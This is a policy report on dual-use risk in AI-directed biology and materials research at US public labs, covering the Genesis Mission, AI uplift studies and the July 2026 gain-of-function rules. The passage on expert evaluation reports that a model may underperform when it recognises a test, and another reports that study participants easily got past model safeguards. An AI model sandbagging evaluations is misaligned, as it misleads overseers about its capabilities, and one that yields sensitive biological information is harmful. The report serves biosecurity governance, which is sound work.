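# Managing Dual-Use Risk in AI-Directed Biology and Materials Research at Publicly Funded Laboratories

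## What dual-use risk is and who is responsible for it in public research

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but its results, materials or methods could also help someone cause serious harm. The standard example is Fritz Haber's synthesis of ammonia, which made cheap fertiliser possible and also supplied German explosives factories in the First World War. Almost any useful result has some harmful application, so a research manager has to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and how much the work would add to what people can already do.

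Governments fund much of the biology, chemistry and materials science in which these judgements arise, and they now also pay for AI systems to do part of the work. A model may propose the protein or alloy that a laboratory makes next, and in some laboratories software also chooses the experiment. These systems can produce designs faster than people can read them, and a tool that has produced a harmless design can be used again to produce a different one. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a legal commentary, raises a similar concern that tools that advance beneficial research might also lower the barriers to harm. The United States is the main case here because it rewrote its rules in July and November 2026 while building a national system to speed up this kind of research.

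### The working vocabulary

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. A mild example is the exact location of a rare orchid, which botanists leave out of a paper because collectors might dig up the plants. AI-directed work often raises this issue because its first product is usually a file (a sequence, a recipe, a set of model weights) that anyone can copy.

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological parts. One might suggest which parts of a laundry enzyme to change so that it works in cold water. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text and other material on nearly every subject. A graduate student might ask one to summarise papers on composting and draft a work plan. Researchers can also connect the two, so that the general-purpose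 model writes the code that runs the biological tool. A reviewer who examines either one alone may misjudge what they can do together.

In silico research takes place entirely on a computer, as when a chemist simulates how a sugar molecule fits into an enzyme. In AI-directed research, an AI system proposes the designs or chooses the next experiments, with or without a person approving each one. For example, software might pick the next firing temperature in a ceramics laboratory. The two categories overlap only partly, because plenty of simulation involves no AI, and an AI system can direct a robot that handles living cells. The distinction between computer and laboratory work also matters legally, because the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), hereafter the "July 2026 policy", leaves most purely computational work outside its prohibitions.

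### Three settings, three chains of responsibility

Public money reaches a laboratory bench by three routes, and the person who can stop an experiment differs with each.

Grants to universities are the most familiar arrangement. A researcher applies, an agency pays, and the university employs the staff and owns the laboratory. Universities led 168 of the 278 projects in the first large round of awards under the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme described below, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The agency reads proposals and progress reports but has no staff in the laboratory. The principal investigator, who is the scientist leading the project, and the university that vouches for the application are responsible for the work day to day.

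Agencies also run their own laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, employs scientists in its own buildings, as does the National Institutes of Health on its Maryland campus. In these laboratories, the agency both funds the research and employs the scientists. It can order work to stop, but it is also overseeing itself.

The third arrangement is the government-owned, contractor-run laboratory, where the state owns the site and equipment, and an outside organisation manages the laboratory under contract and employs most of the staff. The University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory this way for the Department of Energy, according to ESnet's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the department's research network. Sixteen of the department's seventeen national laboratories use this arrangement.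 A federal official who wants a new safeguard at Berkeley normally has to require it through the contract, and the contractor's managers carry it out.

In the life sciences, the July 2026 policy covers all three settings because it applies to investigators and institutions that receive federal funds, as well as agencies that "conduct, fund, or support" the research. A single project can also span the settings. For example, a university team may hold the grant, train its model on a supercomputer at a contractor-run laboratory and use an agency's dataset. Each of these bodies sees only part of the work, and nobody will oversee the whole project unless someone is given that responsibility in advance.

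### The government's levers

Five instruments do most of the work.

- Funding conditions are duties that a researcher or institution accepts in return for public money, on pain of losing it.
- Statutes on listed pathogens require laboratories that hold certain dangerous microbes or toxins to register with the government and to submit the people who handle them to background checks.
- Export control requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries or foreign nationals, and it can apply to a conversation inside an American laboratory.
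- Classification restricts information that could damage national security to people who hold a clearance and need it for their work.
- Control of shared computers and data lets the operator of a system decide who may log in, what they may use and what record their work leaves behind.

In practice, the reach of each control depends on what it is attached to. Pathogen statutes apply to the microbe, and export controls apply to the item or the knowledge, regardless of who paid for either. Control of a shared computer extends to everyone who uses it, including a company that receives no grant. Most of the new American rules on biological research are imposed through funding conditions, which apply to those who receive the money.

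### Where the money stops

A funding condition binds only those who accept the funding, and its main penalty is the loss of that money. For example, under the November 2026 screening policy for synthetic DNA and RNA, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from suppliers that meet federal screening standards, and a violation can bar them from federal funding for up to five years. Private laboratories, companies and individuals have no such duty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, examines this gap in its commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Some suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen every order for convenience, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the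 cost.

Oversight can extend beyond the work a federal grant pays for. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life sciences money must check all of its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work funded by a foundation or a company, and must report the risky part to its main federal funder every year. The policy therefore covers the whole biology programme of a university with one federal biology grant, but not a start-up with the same machines and no grant. It "strongly" encourages the start-up to adopt equivalent oversight and adds that failure to do so may count against later applications, but that matters only to firms that expect to apply. According to a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, stopping the most dangerous pathogen experiments at every American organisation would take further legislation.

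Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case that falls between public and private research. A private scientist might take a model or dataset from a federal system and do the laboratory work independently, with private money. Grant conditions would not apply to that scientist, but the terms on which the government released the model or data might, if they were written with this use in mind. The two lawyers also note that companies and universities can build comparable AI platforms, which may fall outside federal oversight entirely.

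### The Genesis Mission and its Platform

Control of shared computers and data was a minor way to manage risk when each laboratory kept its own. It has become a major one because of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025 through *Executive Order 14363* (2025). The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade by using AI across the sciences.

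The order centres on the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), which is to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers and secure commercial cloud services to simulation and design software, foundation models (large models trained for a whole scientific field), and AI agents that explore possible designs. Users are also to have secure access to open, federal and proprietary datasets and to equipment for autonomous experiments and manufacturing. Much of this already existed but was scattered. The department's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities (large instruments open to outside scientists) shared a network, but ESnet's interview describes dozens of different login systems between them. These inconvenienced honest researchers, but they also hindered anyone seeking to misuse the facilities. A unified system removes that obstacle, but it also gives its operator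 a place to set terms of use, which no one had before.

The Secretary of Energy must establish and operate the Platform. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is responsible for general leadership of the mission. In practice, Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs it. According to a Department of Energy overview, the national laboratories staff its teams for data, infrastructure, models, research challenges and partnerships.

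The order came with a timetable. Counted from the day of signing, its deadlines fell as follows.

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data securely |
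| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories able to run AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| 1 year, then annually | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on the Platform's status and results |

The Department of Energy published a list of 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). It scheduled a fifteen-minute demonstration of the Platform for the mission's summit on July 22. Such a demonstration is modest evidence of a working service, and the department's own descriptions are cautious about part of the system.

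The American Science Cloud is the layer of the Platform meant for open science. It began in October 2025, a month before the order, under the leadership of Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It is meant to make the scattered facilities work as one system, with a common identity layer that gives each scientist one verified identity across all of them. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* page refers to "early prototypes" of its services and to what the system will do "once deployed". The Platform as a whole extends beyond open science, and the department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* fact sheet describes software for both open and classified systems.

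The Department of Energy's July 2026 announcement counts 342 institutions taking part in the 278 selected projects: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofits and 14 others. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), a trade report, states that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the Science Cloud. The department's announcement says only that awardees "will gain" access, and it refers to the Platform rather than the Science Cloud in particular. It adds that selection does not commit the department to fund anyone. The figure is therefore best read as the number of institutions in line for access in July 2026, not the number using the system.

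By late 2026, federal commitments to the Genesis Mission exceeded $5 billion and more than 15 agencies were participating, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). GovCIO counted 33 challenges after the expansion. A further round of awards in October brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Wilkinson (2026) reported the same day, in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, that technology companies had pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. By December, pledges had reached $2.5 billion from 70 partners.

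These are commitments, and an executive order cannot create money or legal authority, as Sokhansanj and Arnold stress. In November, for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) asked Gil about reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. Most of the growth in users may also be still to come. Gil expects 15 agencies to bring their own funding and research communities to the Platform in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). In the same article, he estimates that open models, which others can use and adapt, would need to supply about three quarters of the AI output that the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers consume. This limits what control of the Platform can achieve, because its operators can withhold a laboratory's private data or its adapted version of a model, but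 not the open model underneath, which is available to anyone.

The order does not mention dual-use research. It calls for strict vetting of users and for compliance with classification, privacy and export-control law, but leaves the review of risky biology to other policies. The Energy Department runs the system, while much of the duty to assess how a project could be misused stays with the institutions and agencies that conduct or fund it.

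### Two invented projects

Two imaginary projects show how these duties fall in practice.

In Project A, a university team holds a federal grant to improve enzymes in a soil bacterium that causes no disease in people, animals or plants. The enzymes break down crop waste into raw material for plastics. A biological AI tool on the Platform proposes new enzyme sequences, the team orders the matching DNA from a commercial supplier, and a robotic laboratory at a national laboratory puts the DNA into the bacterium and measures the results. A general-purpose model uses the measurements to suggest the next batch. The government already funds similar work. The October awards include a University of Washington project on AI tools for designing enzymes, and the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* list includes a call for AI that guides autonomous experiments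 towards biofuels and other bioproducts.

Nothing in Project A is dangerous, but it still counts as life sciences research. The July 2026 policy defines that term to cover the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, which reproduces the definition. The project's lead scientist must therefore assess it and attest to the result. Any dual-use concern lies mainly in the method, since a system that improves one protein might help a different user improve another.

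In Project B, scientists at a contractor-run national laboratory use AI to search for alloys that stay strong at very high temperatures, with the aim of making power station turbines more efficient. The model proposes a composition. A furnace and robotic instruments then make and test a small sample, and the model uses the result to make its next proposal. The White House announcement describes a materials challenge with the same loop of prediction, synthesis and measurement. It also lists a separate challenge to find and qualify new materials for the nuclear weapons enterprise.

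An alloy that survives in a turbine may also survive in a jet engine or a missile, so Project B also raises a dual-use question. But it involves no organism, and the July 2026 policy does not apply to it. Its managers have to rely on export control, classification and the laboratory's rules on access to data and machines. Both projects have a partner university abroad, and both teams intend to publish.

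## Judging how much risk an AI tool adds

A federal agency could pay a university to build the enzyme-design tool in Project A, run it on the Platform for approved users, or release it for anyone to download. Before choosing, the agency has to work out what a user could do with the tool that they could not do without it, and how much harm could follow. Researchers call the difference the tool makes "uplift". A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of a dangerous disease provides almost none. Even a routine-looking program may provide a great deal if it cuts a year of specialist work to a week.

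How much risk an AI tool adds depends on who uses it. It may give novices knowledge that trained biologists already have, which increases the number of people able to attempt something harmful. It may also give experts an ability that nobody had before, which increases the worst harm anyone could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws finer distinctions between users. A person working alone gains mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on that information. Insiders can get round checks that stop outsiders, so safeguards inside the model restrain them less. State programmes are already highly capable and may gain relatively little, but a modest improvement to their abilities can matter more.

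Suppose a tool raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 1% to 3%, and an expert's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance triples while the expert's rises by only a fifth, yet the tool adds two successes for every hundred novices who try and ten for every hundred experts. An agency therefore needs to know the starting rate as well as the relative increase, and roughly how many people in each group might try.

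An assessment has five steps. For the two invented projects, they might look like this.

| Step | Project A: enzyme-design tool | Project B: alloy model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capability of concern | Improving proteins other than the enzymes the project needs | Finding alloys suited to jet engines or missiles |
| Choose a comparison | A free protein-design model | Standard simulation software and published data |
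| Test | Run both on harmless proteins with known properties | Run both on alloys with published measurements |
| Estimate the remaining obstacles | Ordering DNA, laboratory skill, time | Raw metals, furnaces, machining, engine tests |
| Decide on safeguards | Open release, checked users only, or no release | The same choices, subject to export control |

### Fixing the comparison in advance

A capability of concern has to be narrow enough to test. An evaluator can check whether a model improves proteins unlike those in its training data, but "helps with biology" is too broad. The evaluator then isolates what the tool contributes by comparing results with and without it. In a study of people, the comparison group usually attempts the same task with ordinary internet access. For a specialised tool, the equivalent comparison is with the best tool the user could already obtain.

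That baseline is often easy to find. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, counts 253 that adapt an existing model. If the original is free to download, the agency needs to judge only what the adaptation adds. But every open release raises the baseline, so each tool in a series can seem to add little risk even when the series as a whole adds a lot. The agency can guard against this by also comparing each new tool with the same older one.

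Evaluators also need to decide beforehand how large a difference counts. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did so for an unreleased general-purpose model. The team, mostly from Amazon, recruited 527 people with little training and asked them to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model and others had only a search engine, and experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

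Only the radiological plans met that standard. The standard is strict because it has two requirements, and a model that only helped people start a plan would not meet both. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert opinion about what might have worked.

### Novices at the computer and at the bench

AI models overtook most specialists on written tests some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But such a test grades the model alone, so it doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

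In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help novices solve computer-based biology problems. Ten participants from outside science and 47 with technical backgrounds worked through eight sets of problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. That comparison probably favours the novices, who had ample time and AI, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. Still, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that more skilful users could have scored higher.

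Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI help with such work, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught safety but gave no technical help.

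Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

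The trial could not narrow the estimate further because so few people finished. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI truly doubled the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, though it provides little evidence that the models gave no help.

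Bad advice contributed to the low scores, which were often explained by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reanalysed the participants' chats and notebooks. The reanalysis focuses on the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that needs no manual skill.

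The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having asked for the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and a workable method. Success at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 41% (12 of 29), although those 29 may simply have been the abler participants. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift. Until someone runs one, a manager should treat the 2025 result as a measurement of 2025 models and assume that current ones help beginners more.

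### New abilities for experts

Fewer studies deal with people who already have the skills. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the biological tests that AI companies report, rates Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant to risk, but notes that they are not standardised. It finds no single test that could serve as the main indicator. It also raises the possibility that a model may underperform when it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is.

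Biological AI tools provide the clearest case of a new ability. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then made the viruses in the laboratory. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, reports that these viruses infected and killed *E. coli*. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that there were 16 of them and that several were more infectious than their natural templates. This work establishes that a model can write an entire working viral genome, but bacteriophages do not infect people, so it does not establish that a model could design a human pathogen.

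Laboratory results of this kind exist for only a few tools, so evaluators need a way to decide which to examine first. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index for this in 2025. They identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to experimental design, and narrowed the list to 57 at the frontier. They then scored each tool on its misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 as "red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "amber", meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the red tools are open source.

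The 57 are the most advanced tools in the field, so the index doesn't show that almost a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. It is most useful for deciding which tools to test first. Zakaria recommends urgently assessing the priority tools in more depth and testing them adversarially.

Most of these tools need a specialist to run them, but general-purpose models may make them easier for non-specialists to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models as agents that could browse the web, run code and carry out several steps unaided. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. They could operate two specialist tools, though most did so inconsistently, and giving them more biological detail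 did not reliably help.

Commercial models also refused many of the riskier requests, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked that time, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without the safeguard. Zhang and colleagues' study gives evaluators reason to measure both the safeguards and the model's capability without them, since 89.6% of its participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. On the Platform, evaluators should test a biological tool and an agent together.

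### What still stands between a design and harm

Sceptics point out that someone still has to make what the AI designs, and that it may not work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in November, makes both points, which computer scores cannot resolve. In the fourth step of an assessment, the evaluator therefore lists what a user would still have to do after the AI had finished, such as obtaining materials, getting past a DNA supplier's checks, working at the bench and recovering from failed attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery separately, because help with one may leave the others as hard as before. Even the 2025 laboratory trial gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials,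 which a person working alone would have to find.

A shortage of data is another obstacle. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report found good data scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 200,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. By contrast, databases hold millions of viral sequences but few measurements of how the viruses behave. The report concluded that models could not reliably predict how transmissible a virus would be or design a new pathogen. It recommended that governments watch for new datasets as an early sign of new abilities.

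Newer results have weakened some of the sceptics' arguments. The AI-designed bacteriophage genomes disprove the general claim that AI cannot design a working virus, though not the narrower claim about human pathogens. In 2026, Lee and colleagues' agents undercut the argument that biological tools are too hard for amateurs to misuse, and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial undercut the argument that the beginners failed because they lacked manual skill.

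The argument about data has held up better. Epoch AI still finds that progress in biological models depends more on the supply and quality of data than on computing power. A design also still has to work in the laboratory, although automation is changing who does the work there. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a laboratory called AutoDNA turns plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built it, prepared its chemicals and dealt with its breakdowns. It handled only DNA and RNA, and its makers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

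Researchers disagree about how much risk AI tools add. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, do not go as far, but they warn against relying on inexperience as protection because they think basic laboratory skills may be enough for some kinds of misuse. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests a lower risk. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since Brent and McKelvey focus on the guidance a model can give, while the trial counted what beginners finished. A funding agency has reason to give more weight to evidence of what people finished, when it exists, but it also has to allow for the delay in getting it. The trial's results appeared about six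 months after the last session, and by then newer models were in use.

### Chemistry and materials

The best-known warning from chemistry is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, reported that software meant to help find safe medicines could also propose large numbers of toxic molecules within hours. They made none of the molecules. The study alerted many chemists to the problem, but it was a computer demonstration with no comparison group, so it could not show how much the software added to what a trained chemist could already do.

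Gupta and colleagues' later study does have a comparison group, though it tested a general-purpose model rather than drug-discovery software. In the chemical part, experts rated 69% of the sampled conversations as expert-level instruction or better. Yet people with the model did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. The model helped somewhat with the non-technical side of existing plans, but too little to meet the standard. Expert-level explanations are therefore weak evidence of uplift when people can find much of the same information with a search engine.

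None of these trials covers alloys, so the managers would have to make their own comparison for Project B. Novices would matter little in it, because a high-temperature alloy is of little military use to someone without a foundry and an engine programme. Those who might gain are the companies and governments that have both. The relevant measure is how much development time the model would save them compared with the simulation software they already own.

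### From a test result to a safeguard

An agency can publish a tool openly, offer it only to users it has checked, run it on a system it controls, or withhold it. These options differ most in whether the agency can reverse its decision. It can close an account or withdraw a hosted service, but, as Zakaria notes, nobody can recall a tool after an open release. When test results are uncertain, it makes sense to begin with a hosted version and widen access later. The delay slows legitimate work, since most users of an enzyme-design tool want to make better enzymes. If an equally capable tool is already freely available, restricting the new one may slow that work for almost no gain in safety.

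Built-in safeguards are uncommon in biological AI tools. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the leading general-purpose models but in only 1.4% of other biological AI models. Some developers leave pathogen data out of training, but anyone who can download the finished model may be able to restore the missing ability with further training. An agency that plans an open release should therefore try to undo the tool's protections and then test it.

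It should also repeat the original test after adding a safeguard. After the radiological result, the developers of the model in Gupta and colleagues' study added new training examples and updated the filters on its output. They then repeated the assessment and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

### Who can do the testing

Companies do most of the testing of general-purpose models, and Epoch AI describes risk assessment before release as standard practice for the leading ones. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and even independent work may draw on industry money. The funders of the 2025 laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Universities build most biological AI tools, and only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey of these tools have a documented risk assessment, so a reviewer will seldom find one to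 read. Epoch AI used AI to extract most of its data from published papers, so it would have missed checks that developers never wrote up.

In Britain, the Chem-Bio team at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies whether advanced models could enable chemical or biological harm, and shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create tools whose developers have withheld some of the details. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, but its initial work will be on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

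The nearest US equivalent in the Congressional Research Service's account is NIST, which studies how to reduce the risks of AI biological design tools as part of its work on DNA screening. Congress has considered bills that would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, but it has passed no law giving an agency broad authority over AI. The November 2026 screening policy is not aimed at developers of design tools. A federal laboratory that creates a protein model therefore cannot assume that anyone else will examine it.

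A laboratory that has no evaluation team and cannot run a large trial can still do a useful assessment by running its tool and a free alternative on the same harmless problems and recording the difference. It can also check whether the model it started from appears in the RAND index, and ask a biosecurity specialist from outside the project to read the results. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase process for institutions: identify the concern, weigh risks against benefits, then decide and keep the decision under review.

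RAND is developing a calculator that will estimate a tool's risk from the characteristics and release plans that developers enter, and suggest safeguards. RAND says the estimate will not certify that a tool is safe. If the laboratory's own comparison shows a large gain in a worrying ability, the laboratory should keep the tool on its own computers and ask the funding agency to find an evaluator. It should repeat the comparison when it retrains the model or connects it to an AI agent or a robot, since the earlier result applies only to the system tested.

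## Reviewing a biology project before and during the work

A test of an AI tool shows what the tool could do for any user. The agency that funds Project A also has to decide whether this team should do this work with this organism, and what would require them to stop. The July 2026 policy, which replaced a series of narrower rules, sets out how to make those decisions for federally funded biology in the United States.

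### From a list of microbes to a test of risk

The earlier rules relied on lists, so a reviewer could settle most cases by looking up the organism. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces these rules to a 2004 National Research Council report, which recommended that experts review certain "experiments of concern". In 2012 the government told its funding agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 named microbes and toxins, and in 2014 it gave research institutions similar duties.

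A list covers only what someone thought to add, and concern was shifting to experiments that give a microbe new properties, usually called "gain-of-function research". Gillum and colleagues explain that the term covers decades of routine genetics as well as a small number of experiments that could make a virus spread more easily between people. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the Obama administration paused such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a framework for reviewing proposals followed in 2017.

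In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the two sets of rules. The new policy would have sent more studies to special review, but it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Institutions had a year to prepare, and the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) gives the effective date as May 6, 2025.

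On May 5, 2025, one day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, and called for a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. The office approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the early September 2025 deadline, and released it on July 28.

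The July 2026 policy defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, spoil food, water or materials, or damage natural resources. The definition includes synthetic components as well as natural ones, and the policy has no list of microbes. This suits AI-directed research better than a list would, since a model can propose something that has no name to look up. But it also means somebody has to make a judgement about every project.

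### Seven outcomes and two thresholds

Work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) if it passes two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
2. weakening a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
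3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or making it harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. This test excludes much ordinary science. For example, a brewer who makes yeast more stable may achieve the fourth outcome but would not harm society.

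The government will not fund DGOF. It may fund "potential" DGOF, research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and could have serious consequences, but only after outside reviewers have checked that the work will not become DGOF. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They can disregard an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely.

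An investigator therefore has to place each experiment on a scale from highly unlikely, through non-trivial, to substantial. Projects rated highly unlikely need no special review, those rated non-trivial need a federal review, and those rated substantial receive no funding. The policy doesn't define these terms numerically, so two competent virologists who agree that an outcome has a 3% chance could still disagree about whether the project needs review.

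### From attestation to award

Before applying for funding, the investigator decides whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to the answer in writing. The investigator must consider technological and informational risks as well as biological ones. The institution then attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. A named official, the institutional contact for DGOF, certifies the application. Most biology proposals need no further DGOF review and go on to ordinary scientific review.

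If the work might qualify, the investigator takes it to the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which accompanies the application. The funding agency does its own check and can flag a project the university missed.

The investigator and the IRE produce a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan only if the agency is seriously considering the proposal. The plan has to describe changes to the experiments that will keep the work from becoming DGOF. It also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, locked laboratories, limits on transferring technology, and advance notice to journals.

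The agency forwards all this to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole government. Earlier policies left much of the judgement to the agency that wanted to fund the work. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can ask for a 30-day review instead if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared health or farming emergency or is critical to national security.

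The panel must include specialists in fields from microbiology and veterinary medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The U.S. Government policy does not list AI, although the panel may add other fields. A panel without AI expertise could judge the organism in an AI-directed project well but have little idea what the software might propose next.

If the agency funds the project, the mitigation plan becomes part of the terms of the award. The IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan and that the plan still fits the work, and the agency has to approve any changes to it.

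### When the work has to stop

A project can change after approval, so the policy also requires investigators to keep evaluating their own research. Their obligations depend on what has changed.

| What the investigator notices | Required response |
|---|---|
| A project that never went to the ITPRB now looks like potential DGOF | Halt, write an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE, and inform the funding agency |
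| A project that the ITPRB reviewed has become riskier | Halt, and tell the IRE, the institutional contact and the agency, who decide whether to change the plan or review it again |
| Any project may now be DGOF | Halt immediately, and tell all three within 24 hours |

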